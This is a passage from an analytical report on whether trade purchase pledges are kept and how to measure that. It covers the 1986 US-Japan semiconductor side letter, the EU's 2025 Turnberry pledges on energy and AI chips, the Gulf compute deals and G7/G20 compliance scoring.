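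In the public agreement, reproduced in The Wire China's *Japan US Semiconductor Agreement* (2024), Japan agreed to "impress upon" its chip producers and users the need to take advantage of new openings for foreign firms. Both governments expected "gradual and steady" improvement. The market-share figure appeared only in the secret letter, reproduced in the World and Japan Database's *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter*. In it, Japan "recognizes the U.S. semiconductor industry's expectation" that foreign-owned companies will reach "at least slightly above 20 percent" of the Japanese market in five years, and "considers that this can be realized and welcomes its realization".

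The expectation is an American industry's, and Japan only calls it achievable and welcome. Under the next sentence, the result depends on competition, the foreign companies' sales efforts, Japanese buyers and both governments, so either side could blame the other for a shortfall. Japan did promise to encourage its companies to buy foreign chips and to set up an organisation to help foreign firms sell them. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) opened that organisation in 1987, so on a literal reading Japan was keeping its word even though the foreign share had barely changed.

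The negotiators disagree about where the 20 percent figure came from. Kunkel (2001) interviewed them a decade later for *Demanding Results*. Clayton Yeutter, the US Trade Representative, said his office had developed the number, because American firms had about 8 percent of the Japanese market and over 40 percent of markets elsewhere. His deputy, Michael Smith, called it "a Japanese idea". The Japanese negotiator, Makoto Kuroda, said that Yeutter had insisted on some number to satisfy the industry and that Japan had agreed only to recognise the industry's hope. *Semiconductors* (Lincoln 1994), a note to Walter Mondale, the American ambassador in Tokyo, contradicts Smith. It relays a colleague's account that Smith himself had told MITI that the American share would be at least 20 percent if there were no barriers.

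Kuroda objected to any guarantee, saying, "We are not buying; the private sector is buying." The same objection applies to many purchase pledges, including the European Union's 2025 pledge on American AI chips.

Irwin (1996) argues in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* that keeping the letter secret let both governments deny that they had divided up a market, but hurt the Americans more. Japan denied making any commitment, and Washington could not publicly produce the text it was holding Japan to. The Trade Representative's office even withheld the letter from other American agencies.

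### Tariffs within eight months

Foreign companies had 8.5 percent of the Japanese chip market just before the agreement and 8.6 percent in the second half of 1986. Although the letter allowed five years, the Reagan administration read "gradual and steady" as requiring measurable progress from the start. In January 1987 it gave Japan 60 days to show it was enforcing the agreement. On 17 April it imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. The administration attributed $165 million of this to the lack of progress on market share and $135 million to continued dumping in other countries.

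Some American officials doubted that Japan had broken a promise. W. Allen Wallis, then a senior State Department official, told Kunkel that the Japanese had "adamantly refused to make any commitment or even to say it was a target". Colleagues had told him that Japan had agreed to a market share for foreign firms, and he had replied that his department would help enforce this if that was true. He learned of the refusal only later. Yeutter, by contrast, remembered the episode as the first time that Japan "got caught with a definitive commitment".

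The letter set no penalty for a shortfall, so Washington retaliated under its own trade law. Japan's steelmakers had faced a similar threat under Nixon, but this time the United States carried it out. It never retaliated over the Phase One deal. China's obligations there were far clearer, but US tariffs already covered most Chinese goods.

### How a ministry moved private buyers

MITI had no legal power to make companies buy foreign chips, and many ignored it until the tariffs hit exports from companies such as NEC, Toshiba, Hitachi and Matsushita. Japan's big chipmakers were also among its biggest chip buyers. Irwin mentions reports that some MITI officials were secretly pleased, because the tariffs showed Japanese firms that they should follow the ministry's directives. The case partly fits both general accounts of broken promises. The initial shortfall looks like the limited capacity that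 Chayes and Chayes emphasise, but the remedy was the punishment that Downs and colleagues recommend, and it worked partly by giving the ministry more authority over firms.

MITI's pressure on companies to buy foreign chips then became routine. In 1988 the Japanese electronics industry formed a committee of 56 companies that together bought about three-quarters of the country's chips, and MITI officials visited them regularly. More than 50 companies drew up purchasing plans with sales targets and updated them twice a year for the American government. In 1992 MITI raised the number of companies it was pressing from 60 to 226. Linn Williams, who negotiated the 1991 renewal, described to Kunkel a purchasing manager choosing between a Japanese supplier and one in Milwaukee, with "the MITI guy coming in on Thursday" to ask how many foreign chips the firm had bought.

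The governments renewed the agreement in June 1991. Foreign companies' share was still well short of 20 percent, and the new text moved that figure from the secret letter into the agreement itself and extended the deadline to the end of 1992. The governments also declared the figure "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor". In exchange, Washington lifted the remaining $165 million of tariffs, which had been in place for four years. Bartl (1992), in *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, reported doubts that the deal would work without enforcement measures, and argued that new sanctions could hurt the American electronics industry as much as Japan's. In August 1992 the US Trade Representative, Carla Hills, nonetheless warned that sanctions were likely without substantial improvement. In the last quarter of that year the foreign share rose by 4.3 percentage points to 20.2 percent,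 three times the next largest quarterly rise.

The figures below come from Irwin, Kunkel and the trade publication Tech Monitor.

| Quarter | Foreign share | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 1986 | 8.5% | Last full quarter before the agreement |
| January–March 1987 | 9.0% | American tariffs followed in April |
| July–September 1989 | 13.6% | |
| January–March 1991 | 13.4% | Renewal followed in June |
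| October–December 1991 | 14.4% | The original five years had run out |
| July–September 1992 | 15.9% | Hills warned of new sanctions |
| October–December 1992 | 20.2% | The new deadline |
| July–September 1993 | 18.1% | Washington sought emergency talks |
| October–December 1995 | 29.6% | Highest share on record |
| January–March 1996 | 26.9% | Japan had first reported 30.6% |

At the original deadline, foreign companies had reached about 72 percent of the target share but had made only about half the gain they needed, some 6 of 11.5 percentage points. A year later they narrowly met the target for a single quarter. By the second quarter of 1993 their share had slipped to 19.2 percent, and the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Share of Japanese Semiconductor Market Slips* (1993) reported that the two sides still disagreed about whether Japan had made a commitment or only set a target.

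The two governments also disagreed about how large the foreign share was. Before the renewal, American officials counted 13.1 percent and Japanese officials 17.9 percent, according to Tech Monitor, partly because the Japanese figure included chips that IBM's Japanese subsidiary supplied within its own group rather than selling on the open market. The 1991 agreement kept both formulas. Washington's preferred formula excluded such in-house supply and classified chips by place of final assembly, while Tokyo's included it and classified chips by brand. The gap of almost five percentage points between the two earlier counts was larger than the jump that finally met the target, so the choice of formula could have decided whether Japan had kept its promise.

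### Did the target cause the rise?

Sceptics explain the rise in foreign chips' share of the Japanese market by market conditions rather than Japan's promise. Tech Monitor attributed the late-1992 jump to demand for American-made microprocessors, which held up while demand for the cheap chips in consumer products slumped. Foreign companies can gain share this way without selling more, because the rest of the market shrinks. The Heritage Foundation's *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire* argued that market forces and sound business decisions explained the rise from 14 percent in 1991 to over 29 percent. The dollar had also fallen steeply against the yen after 1985, which made American chips cheaper in Japan.

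If the first explanation were right, the foreign share would have grown mainly because Japan was buying more of the chips that Americans made best. But the economist Kenneth Flamm, whose results Kunkel summarises, found that only a small part of the growth came from a shift in what Japan bought. Most came from foreign firms winning more sales within individual types of chip, and much of it was in memory chips and custom-designed chips, where they had no great technical advantage. Irwin, a critic of market-share targets, also finds little support for the microprocessor explanation. He thinks MITI's pressure and the greater presence of American firms in Japan probably account for the rise.

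The timing also suggests that pressure mattered, since the largest jump came in the deadline quarter, soon after a threat of sanctions. But the foreign share rose by another nine points between 1992 and 1995, although the agreement set no target for those years. Market forces probably explain more of this later rise, though American officials were still pressing Japan, and companies that had designed foreign chips into their products had reason to keep buying them. Pressure most likely brought the rise forward by some years, but nobody has estimated how many.

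### What the agreement cost

Irwin is most critical of the other half of the 1986 deal, in which Japan agreed to stop dumping. To raise export prices, MITI pushed Japanese firms to produce fewer memory chips, which in effect helped them act as a cartel. The price of a standard memory chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, though Irwin attributes this mainly to a boom in demand for computers. Japanese producers earned an estimated $1.2 billion on one type of memory chip in 1988 alone. Only two American firms selling memory chips on the open market were left to benefit, and American computer makers paid the higher prices. Irwin cites a rough calculation that computer manufacturing lost one job for every job the deal saved in memory chips.

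In 1988 a panel of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade ruled that Japan's monitoring of export prices to other countries broke trade rules. It did not find that the market-access terms discriminated in favour of American firms, but it did not consider the secret letter. The market-share promise did much less economic damage than the price controls. Its harms were the $165 million of tariffs and the precedent of governments negotiating market shares. MITI came to dislike that precedent, and after the US government complained in 1993, a MITI official told the Wall Street Journal that Japan would never again negotiate such an agreement.

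### Forty-five agreements, as companies saw them

The chip deal was one of many trade agreements between the United States and Japan. In January 1997 the American Chamber of Commerce in Japan, which represents American business there, published an assessment of 45 major agreements made since 1980. Blustein (1997) reported in *US trade pacts lack impact* that the assessment rated 13 as successful, 18 as marginally successful and 10 as failures. The other four, including the 1996 chip agreement, which was only months old, had mixed results or could not yet be judged. Overall, 29 percent were successful, or 69 percent including the marginal successes.

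The Chamber asked people at the affected companies and trade associations in both countries how things had changed after each agreement. They scored agreements from 1 to 10. Ira Wolf, a Chamber board member who worked for Eastman Kodak, said an agreement was successful "if at the end of the day we see results", by which he meant higher sales. This is a sensible test of whether a deal was worth having for exporters, and the respondents knew their markets. But it doesn't show what sales would have been without the deal. Many of the companies had also lobbied for these agreements or hoped for further ones. Robert Orr, the Chamber vice-president who discussed the results with reporters, represented Motorola, and Washington had pressed Japan over mobile phones on Motorola's behalf.

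The Chamber's main lesson was that Washington should keep pressing Tokyo after signing an agreement. Its president, Bill Beagles, said Americans had long assumed that an agreement with Japan "spoke for itself", and had learned otherwise, The Japan Times reported. The Chamber also wanted Washington to threaten sanctions only when it was able and willing to impose them, because bluffing had eroded American credibility. The individual ratings partly support this. Companies gave the 1980 agreement on buying by Japan's national telephone company a 2 and a 1989 mobile-phone deal a 3, but a further mobile-phone deal in 1994 got a 10. They gave a 1990 agreement on wood products a 6, and raised it to 8 when they took into account that Washington later put Japan on a Section 301 watch list. However, agreements on manufactured goods that came out of Section 301 cases averaged only about 7, against about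 6 for the rest, so threats may help but don't fully explain which agreements succeeded.

A credible threat can also produce an agreement that the two sides interpret differently. In 1995 the two governments reached a deal on cars hours before the United States was due to put 100 percent tariffs on 13 Japanese luxury models. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the American side called the pact "broad, detailed and quantifiable", while Japanese negotiators said they had avoided any government guarantees. Companies rated the deal 8. By then the threat was also becoming harder to use, because Japan warned that unilateral tariffs would break the rules of the new World Trade Organization.

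### The same agreements in the trade figures

In *Do US-Japan Bilateral Trade Agreements Affect International Trade?* (2000), the economist Theresa Greaney studied 15 agreements on manufactured goods. Some covered several industries, and some industries had several agreements, so she had 27 pairs of an industry and an agreement. For each pair, she compared how fast Japan's imports grew before and after the deal, using data from 1980 to 1995. To separate the effects of an agreement from a general boom in the product, she also looked at Japan's imports from Europe and elsewhere, and at American exports to other countries.

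Japan's imports from the United States grew more slowly after the agreement in 13 to 18 of the 27 cases, depending on whether the "after" period began in the year of the deal or the next. Growth in imports of the same goods from other countries slowed in only 8 or 9. Greaney then used a standard statistical test of whether growth changed at the time of the agreement by more than its usual ups and downs. She repeated the test after subtracting the growth of industries that had no agreement, to remove the effects of exchange rates and recessions. Six cases remained as possible successes.

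Only one of the six cases involved imports from the United States, and it is a weak example. Japan's imports of American-made cars grew 155 percent in 1988, the year after talks on cars and car parts. But the talks had produced little more than announcements about statistics and vehicle inspections, and growth in Japan's imports of European cars slowed at the same time, so some buyers may have switched from European to American-made cars. Many of the extra cars in later years were Japanese brands built in American factories. By 1995 Japan registered 84,722 of these, against 38,111 from the three big Detroit companies. Three of the other five cases involved leather, where Japan's concessions had mostly concerned aluminium and other goods. The last two involved telecommunications equipment and chips in 1986, where the agreements plausibly helped exporters from outside the United States.

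Greaney converted her results into ratings on the same 1-to-10 scale, and they did not correlate significantly with the Chamber's. Companies gave the chip agreements an 8, for example, while her ratings ranged from 2.2 to 4.2.

The chip case shows most clearly why the two methods disagree. The 1986 letter covered sales by foreign-owned companies and did not mention where they made their chips. Greaney's ratings for American producers counted goods shipped from the United States. A chip that an American firm made in Southeast Asia and sold in Tokyo would count towards the 20 percent and please the company, but her data would record it as an import from another country. Japan's chip imports from other countries did grow faster after both agreements, which fits this explanation. Her product category also included products other than semiconductors.

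Other differences apply to all the agreements. Companies may have judged compliance, meaning whether Japan did what it had agreed to do, rather than effectiveness, and Japan could comply with an unambitious deal that changed little. A deal might also have made business in Japan cheaper without raising sales. Greaney's test, on the other hand, could have missed real effects. She had only about 15 years of erratic annual growth rates for each industry, so the test could detect only large and fairly sudden changes, and the chip share rose over six years. Her failure to find an effect in most cases is therefore weak evidence that there was none, but it is stronger evidence against the claim that these agreements usually produced large gains for factories in the United States.

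Earlier studies of trade data had reached opposite conclusions. Greaney describes a 1991 report for Congress that measured sales and found that American exports to Japan grew faster in sectors with agreements than overall. A 1997 study by the economist Marcus Noland, which Greaney also describes, measured openness instead and found that American trade actions had no significant effect on hidden barriers. Politicians may have had a different goal. Greaney cites a study of the 1995 car deal that found no measurable effect on carmakers' profits in either country, but a measurable improvement in President Clinton's chances of re-election.

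## The European Union's 2025 pledge to buy American energy and AI chips

On 27 July 2025 Donald Trump and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive arm), agreed a trade deal at Turnberry, Trump's golf resort in Scotland. The United States would cap its tariffs on most European goods at 15 percent. The EU would drop its tariffs on American industrial goods and buy $750 billion of American energy and at least $40 billion of American AI chips. The chip pledge applies the purchase targets used in trade deals to compute, and its first results suggest that nobody has yet found a good way to measure whether it is being met.

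### Verbs and dates

The two sides published written terms on 21 August. In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), the United States "commits to apply" the 15 percent tariff ceiling, while the EU only "intends to procure" American liquefied natural gas (LNG), oil and nuclear products, "with an expected offtake valued at $750 billion through 2028". The EU also "intends to purchase" at least $40 billion of American AI chips "for its computing centres". In return for tighter European security rules on chips, the United States "will endeavour to facilitate" exports of the chips.

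The White House had used firmer language in its July fact sheet, which described the EU as "purchasing $750 billion of U.S. energy exports through 2028" (quoted in the American Action Forum's *Is the $750B U.S.-EU Energy Deal a Fantasy?*). The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU-US Joint Statement* calls the August joint statement political "and not legally binding".

The energy pledge has an amount and an end date, but the chip pledge has no date and its amount is unsettled. The Commission put the amount at €40 billion in its questions and answers, which at late-2025 exchange rates is about $7 billion more than the joint statement's figure.

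### Buyers the Commission cannot command

European companies buy most of the EU's oil and gas, and the European Commission has no power to tell them which suppliers to use. Three days after the deal, the Commission acknowledged that "commercial decisions naturally belong to companies" in *EU-US trade deal explained* (2025), a note on the deal's energy terms. It can, however, run AggregateEU, a service that collects orders from European gas buyers and matches them with suppliers. Beijing, by contrast, could have state-owned firms buy soybeans at a loss. The economist Paul Krugman makes the same contrast in *Fossil Fool* and adds that the Commission is not even a government.

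The energy target would have been out of reach even if the EU could order companies to buy American energy. The EU imported about $430 billion of energy in 2024, according to the American Action Forum, so buying $250 billion a year from the United States would be well over half of that total. Replacing all remaining Russian shipments with American ones would add only about $20 billion a year to US sales. Oil makes up about two-thirds of the energy trade by value, and the German Marshall Fund's *Powering Forward* (2025) calculates that the EU would have to buy more than half its oil from the United States, up from 14 percent. Long-term contracts with Norway, Kazakhstan and others already cover much of that demand. US LNG export terminals were running at full capacity, and a new one takes years to build.

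The Commission therefore promised purchases that it had no power to order, in quantities that the market could hardly supply. *All the trade promises* (Gijs, Munster and colleagues, 2026), a POLITICO review of the deal a year on, describes the energy pledge as "never realistic in the first place".

More public money is connected to the chip pledge than to the energy pledge. In *What the US-EU $40 Billion Chip Deal Means*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, Pablo Chavez identified a little over $2 billion for "AI Factories", which are public supercomputing centres, and a target of more than $23 billion for up to five "gigafactories" of 100,000 AI chips each. Much of this total of about $26 billion would go to buildings and running costs, and the Commission had not yet awarded any gigafactories when he wrote. At a rough market price of $30,000 to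 $40,000 per advanced AI chip, five full gigafactories would need $15 billion to $20 billion of chips, at most half the pledge. Chavez saw three ways to reach $40 billion: let purchases run past 2028, enlarge EU budgets, or count what member states buy on their own. He thought the first was the easiest. The pledge sets no deadline for buying the chips, so the EU could do this without breaking its word.

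### Forty-one percent of the pace

The most careful public tracking is in *One Year Since Turnberry* (Evenett, 2026), which compares American customs records for the nine months after the deal came into effect, September 2025 to May 2026, with those for the same months a year earlier. Sales in a basket of customs codes chosen to match the joint statement's wording on gas, oil and nuclear products rose 29 percent, from $53.5 billion to $69.0 billion.

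Meeting the $750 billion pledge over the 40 months from September 2025 to December 2028 would require sales of about $18.8 billion a month. Actual sales averaged $7.7 billion a month, or 41 percent of that.

That figure is the share of the target reached. Evenett's numbers can also be used to calculate the additional share, and using other baselines or periods changes the result again.

| Energy measure | Billions of dollars a month | Result |
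|---|---|---|
| Share of target pace, counting from September 2025 | 7.7 of 18.8 | 41% |
| Share of target pace, counting only 2026 to 2028 | 7.7 of 20.8 | 37% |
| Share if Europe had bought the same as a year earlier | 5.9 of 18.8 | 32% |
| Additional share, from the year-earlier baseline | 1.7 of 12.8 | 13% |
| Additional share, from the Commission's stated baseline | −0.7 to +0.2 of 10.4 to 11.3 | −6% to +1% |

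The last row uses the Commission's statement, in its July 2025 energy note, that the EU was already importing $90 billion to $100 billion of American energy a year, or $7.5 billion to $8.3 billion a month. By that measure, Europe was buying about as much nine months after the deal as before it. The Commission's baseline is probably too high for this comparison, because it includes nuclear fuel services, which are missing from goods trade, and because the Commission later put 2024 purchases of American fuel at around €70 billion in its questions and answers. The year-earlier baseline is better, and an additional share of 13 percent is a poor result.

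To catch up by the end of 2028, the EU would have to buy about $22 billion a month from June 2026, nearly three times the rate Evenett measured.

### The Commission's rival count

An EU official told Euronews that the EU would exceed the target, and the Commission counted more than $250 billion for 2025 alone, according to Corlin (2026), in *Four things to know one year after the Turnberry agreement*. The Commission's figure differs from Evenett's because it combines imports with the value of deals that European buyers had signed, while Evenett added up fuel that left American ports.

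The German Marshall Fund estimates that a typical 20-year LNG contract is worth roughly $20 billion. A contract signed in 2025 adds that full amount to the Commission's tally at once, but even if deliveries started immediately, it would bring in about $1 billion of gas a year, or perhaps $3 billion by the end of 2028. An earlier Commission tally of €200 billion for the first eleven months of 2025 included a €42 billion deal for nuclear reactors in Poland, according to a news report carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. The 2025 total also covers the seven months before the two leaders shook hands.

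The word "offtake" in the joint statement gives the Commission some justification for a looser count, since the energy trade uses it for the estimated value of long-term supply deals. But in July 2025 the Commission explained its $250 billion a year as "the estimated average of overall EU energy imports from the US", plus some investment and services in nuclear technology. That definition excludes gas due for delivery in 2040. The looser count suits the officials who negotiated the deal, as it did with China's soybeans.

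Either total also depends on energy prices, as the American Action Forum pointed out, because the target is set in dollars, as China's was under Phase One.

### Did the pledge sell any energy?

Price changes soon both lowered and raised EU spending on American energy. *EU cuts energy costs from the US despite loud promises* (Komersant Ukrainian, 2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that the EU spent 7 percent less on American oil and gas in the last four months of 2025 than a year earlier. It imported more, but prices had fallen. Evenett's nine-month total still rose by 29 percent. The two sets of data are not identical, but most of his increase must have come in 2026.

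In 2026, war with Iran disrupted the energy market while the EU was phasing out Russian gas. Both would have raised American sales without any pledge, and Corlin links record purchases of American LNG and oil to them. The phase-out is backed by EU law, and the Commission had wanted it long before Turnberry. To that extent, the pledge is an example of the selection effect, because an existing plan was presented as a concession.

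At the time of the deal, the data firm Kpler (2025) forecast that EU purchases of American LNG would rise from $20 billion in 2024 to $41 billion in 2026, allowing for the loss of Russian supplies. This forecast is a rough estimate of what gas sales would have been without the pledge, and it implies a gain of about $9 billion over five months. Evenett found that American LNG sales to the EU in January to May 2026 were $6.7 billion above the same months of 2024. The two sources may value cargoes differently, but on this comparison gas sales did no better than analysts expected from market forces, even with a war pushing buyers toward American suppliers.

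Oil and gas together look better against a different forecast. The American Action Forum used projections from the US Energy Information Administration to estimate exports to the EU of $207 billion over 2026 to 2028, or $69 billion a year. Evenett's nine months of data equate to $92 billion a year, a third more. But the forecast is in 2024 dollars, leaves out nuclear fuel, and predates the war. The extra $23 billion a year is best treated as an upper limit on what the pledge could have added, and the war probably accounts for most of it.

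The pledge may have had effects that these numbers don't include. Political encouragement may have contributed to some of the long-term contracts that European companies signed in 2025, which will deliver gas later. Nobody has separated those contracts from the ones that companies would have signed anyway to replace Russian supplies.

### Counting American AI chips

For chips, Evenett used customs heading 8542, which covers all integrated circuits and their parts. American exports to the EU under that heading rose from $2.0 billion to $3.2 billion over the same nine-month periods, and the later figure is about $0.36 billion a month. If the EU means to spend $40 billion by the end of 2028, it needs to buy about $1 billion a month. Evenett treats $0.36 billion as an upper bound, because the heading includes many chips unrelated to AI, and concludes that purchases "are not on track".

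The text sets no deadline, so the EU is neither ahead of schedule nor behind it. His conclusion depends on a deadline, which he acknowledges by making the conclusion conditional.

A more serious problem is that the upper bound covers only the value of bare chips shipped from the United States to Europe, while most American AI chips reach their buyers on boards or in servers shipped from other countries. Nvidia, the largest supplier, designs its chips in California and has most of them made in Taiwan. Manufacturers there and in Mexico mount them on boards and build the boards into servers. Customs officers normally record a server as a computer, under heading 8471, and an accelerator board as a computer part or unit, under 8471 or 8473. Evenett's count includes neither heading. It also excludes anything shipped directly from Taiwan or Mexico to Europe, because he used American export records.

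| Purchase | In Evenett's chip count? | Within the pledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control chips shipped from Texas to a German car factory | Yes | No |
| An Nvidia accelerator board shipped from the United States to a French supercomputer | No | Yes |
| Nvidia servers built in Mexico for a public computing centre in Finland | No | Yes |
| The same servers for an American cloud company's data centre in Ireland | No | Unclear |
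| A French start-up renting Nvidia chips in a Virginia data centre | No | Probably not |

His figure can therefore overcount in some ways and undercount in others, and it is not an upper bound on the pledge. European purchases of American AI chips may be well above or well below $1 billion a month. Japan's 1986 promise on foreign chips led to a similar dispute over what to count.

To count chip purchases toward the pledge, the two governments would have to make decisions they have not announced. They would have to define an AI chip, perhaps using the performance thresholds in American export controls. They would have to count chips as American by the designer's nationality, wherever the factory is, and decide whether a $400,000 server counts in full or only for the chips inside it. They would also have to decide who counts as the buyer. "Its computing centres" most naturally means centres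 that the EU and its member states fund, which would exclude the American cloud companies that run large data centres in Europe. Including those companies would make the pledge far easier to meet.

With those rules in place, the data could come from three sources. Public supercomputer contracts usually name the supplier and the price. European import records list servers and boards by country of origin, so they would include shipments from Taiwan and Mexico, but also servers with no AI chips in them. Chip companies know where they send their products and could report totals to both governments. Company reports would give the best count, but companies guard these figures closely and would need a reason to share them.

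Even a perfect count would not show how much purchases had risen, because neither side has published a figure for what Europe was buying in 2024. Few suppliers outside the United States could equip a 100,000-chip data centre, so nearly any large AI centre that Europe builds will use American chips, with or without a pledge. If the EU reaches $40 billion, the most likely cause will be its own demand for computing power, in which case the pledge will have had almost no effect.

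### After the Supreme Court ruling

The EU made these pledges to limit American tariffs. On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that most of the tariffs Trump had imposed in 2025 were illegal, because the emergency-powers law he used did not authorise them. In the European Parliament's *EU–US trade legislation*, Bernd Lange, who chairs the Parliament's trade committee, said "a key instrument used on the US side" was gone. The Parliament stopped work on the law that would cut European tariffs.

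This was the EU's chance to leave the deal, if the threat of tariffs was all that held it there. The Commission instead asked Washington to keep its side, with the slogan that Fortune used as a headline, *A deal is a deal* (2026). Within days, Trump announced new duties on a different legal basis. European lawmakers resumed their work, member states gave final approval on 25 June, and the EU removed its tariffs on 1 July, ahead of the 4 July deadline Trump had set.

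The EU had good reason to think the tariff threat would return. The replacement tariffs were due to expire on 24 July, and Washington was already preparing others under Section 301, the law it had used against Japan in 1987. *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Washington proposed these tariffs on 14 trading partners in November 2026, after federal courts had cut back its tariff programme twice that year. *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the EU would keep its 15 percent ceiling under the proposal, while China's rate could reach 40 percent if its truce with Washington collapsed. The new duties could not take effect before a hearing in January. The ceiling was therefore worth protecting for the EU, even though the original tariffs were unlawful.

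Both sides gave the purchase pledges less attention. The EU's tariff cuts expire in 2029, and the Commission can suspend them if the United States breaks its commitments. The EU attached no such conditions to the energy and chip purchases and had little need to, because they are statements of intent that it can simply not act on. The European Commission's *The EU-US trade deal*, a summary dated July 2026, still lists an intention to buy American energy but omits the $750 billion figure and does not mention AI chips.

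Washington was pressing the EU on other matters. In August 2026 it urged the EU to ease its laws on companies' responsibility for their supply chains, according to CNA's *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026). The Section 301 cases that Corlin describes concern forced labour, overcapacity and German drug prices. The administration could also point to a fall in the EU's goods trade surplus with the United States, from $92.4 billion in January to May 2024 to $31.7 billion in the same months of 2026. Evenett still thinks the missed purchases could become a source of conflict, and Washington could cite them as a grievance if it wanted one.

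Energy sales rose in the months after the ruling weakened the tariff threat, when one would expect them to fall if European companies had been buying to avoid tariffs. The war makes this weak evidence, but it fits the rest of the record. The threat influenced the Commission and the Parliament, which could change tariff law, but probably not the refiners and utilities that buy fuel.

### The Gulf compute deals

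Two months before Turnberry, Trump returned from a tour of the Gulf with compute announcements that were larger, relative to the buyers' economies, than the European pledge. Unlike in Europe, the buyers were companies close to their governments, with money and orders to spend it. The obstacle here was the American government, which must license exports of advanced AI chips to the Gulf.

Saudi Arabia's new state-backed AI company, Humain, said it would buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000 of the GB300 model. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the Abu Dhabi company G42 was to build a campus of AI data centres with 5 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The campus's first project, a 1-gigawatt site called Stargate UAE for OpenAI and partners, was to open its first 200 megawatts in 2026. Reuters reported a preliminary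 agreement that would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, about a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there.

Licences came more slowly and in smaller amounts. By autumn 2025 Microsoft had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE, under licences from the Biden administration, and in September it received permission for the equivalent of 60,400 more. A GB300 is many times more powerful than the A100, which dates from 2020, so 60,400 A100s are equivalent to only several thousand GB300s. In October Bloomberg reported the first approvals under the May agreement, worth several billion dollars, with none for G42. On 19 November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each.

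For G42, that was about a third of the 100,000 chips Reuters had reported as its yearly share. For Humain, it covered the first order of 18,000 but only a small part of the several hundred thousand. Six months after the announcements, the United States had licensed a modest fraction of the chips, which was faster progress than on Europe's chip pledge but much slower than the headlines implied. A licence also doesn't prove that the chips were shipped. A fair record of the Gulf deals would keep separate totals for chips announced, licensed, shipped and running, all in one unit. The most useful single check on the UAE's promise is to compare the power Stargate UAE is drawing with the 200 megawatts due in 2026.

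Saudi Arabia has made large promises to Trump before. When Trump visited Riyadh in May 2017, the White House announced nearly $110 billion of immediate arms sales and $350 billion over ten years. Within weeks, Bruce Riedel, a former CIA officer at the Brookings Institution, pointed out that there were no contracts, only letters of interest or intent, and that the list included items under discussion since the Obama administration. By October 2018, according to the Pentagon, Saudi Arabia had signed letters of offer and acceptance, which commit the buyer, for $14.5 billion, or 13 percent of the $110 billion. The next month it signed for a missile defence system worth about $15 billion, which brought the share to about 27 percent after eighteen months.

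The Saudi government was the only buyer of those weapons, so it cannot argue, as Brussels can, that private companies decide what to buy. Arms deals take years to negotiate, and the letters undercount sales that companies make directly. But the total combined new orders, old orders and hoped-for sales, much as the Commission's energy tally later combined imports with contracts. In May 2025 Saudi Arabia promised to invest $600 billion in the United States, and in November its crown prince raised the figure to almost $1 trillion, close to the country's annual output. The compute deals are more credible than that figure because they name a buyer, a supplier and a product, and Humain's first order was small enough for a single licence to cover.

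## Promises made at G7 and G20 summits

Summit promises number in the thousands, while the purchase pledges are only a handful of cases, each with its own complications. Every year since 1996, researchers at the University of Toronto have checked whether the G7 countries kept the promises in their summit communiqué, the joint statement leaders issue at the end. A related group does the same for the G20, a forum of 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union. Together they have built the largest dataset on non-binding commitments.

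### From communiqué to score

The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) defines a commitment as a collective, measurable promise of future action in a communiqué, worded so that it binds the members politically. Coders judge whether the wording is politically binding mostly by the verb. "Pledge", "will" and "intend to" qualify, while "welcome" and "urge" do not. Coders also split compound promises, so a pledge to reduce dependence on imported energy through conservation and alternative sources counts as two commitments.

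The groups can score only a small selection of commitments. They scored 20 of the 148 from the G7's 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, and 13 of the 174 from the G20's 2024 summit in Rio de Janeiro. They look for important commitments spread across the summit's themes and documents rather than picking at random, and then prefer ones that members can act on within a year and that have reliable public information.

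Volunteer analysts then score what each member did between one summit and the next, giving +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. If members promise $100 billion over five years, for example, each has to raise its share of the first $20 billion within a year. The analysts write separate guidelines for every commitment, because partial compliance means something different for signing a treaty than for funding aid.

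To turn an average score into a percentage, the groups add 1, divide by 2 and multiply by 100. A score of −1 becomes 0 percent, 0 becomes 50 percent and +1 becomes 100 percent.

### How +0.307 became both one-third and 66 percent

The economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels did the original study of this kind, assessing 209 economic and energy commitments that G7 leaders made between 1975 and 1989 and finding an average score of +0.307. Kirton and Cormier (2015) give this score as "66%" in *The Course and Causes of Compliance with G7 Climate Change Commitments*. Daniels (2005) writes in *The Significance of the Economic Summits* that leaders delivered on "about one-third" of their economic commitments.

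The Toronto formula gives (0.307 + 1) / 2 = 0.6535, or 65 percent, so 66 is slightly too high. Daniels treats the raw score of 0.307 as a proportion, or 31 percent.

The better reading depends on what a score of 0 meant. Kirton and Cormier mention that the next researcher to score summits, Ella Kokotsis, was stricter because she gave −1 to a country that did nothing. This implies that von Furstenberg and Daniels gave inaction a higher score, presumably 0. If so, a G7 that ignored all its promises would score 50 percent once converted. The raw +0.307 means that leaders went about 31 percent of the way from doing nothing to full delivery, which is similar to the additional share used for purchase pledges. Daniels's "one-third" is therefore the fairer summary. He also found that the average differed from zero in a statistical test, and concluded that the promises had some content but fell well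 short of full compliance.

On the current scale inaction scores −1, so the conversion makes more sense, but the percentage is still not the share of promises kept. An average score equals the share of +1s minus the share of −1s. An average of +0.61 could come from 61 percent full compliance with no failures, or from about 80 percent full compliance and 20 percent failure, and the formula converts both to about 80 percent. Finding out how often members fully complied requires counting the +1s.

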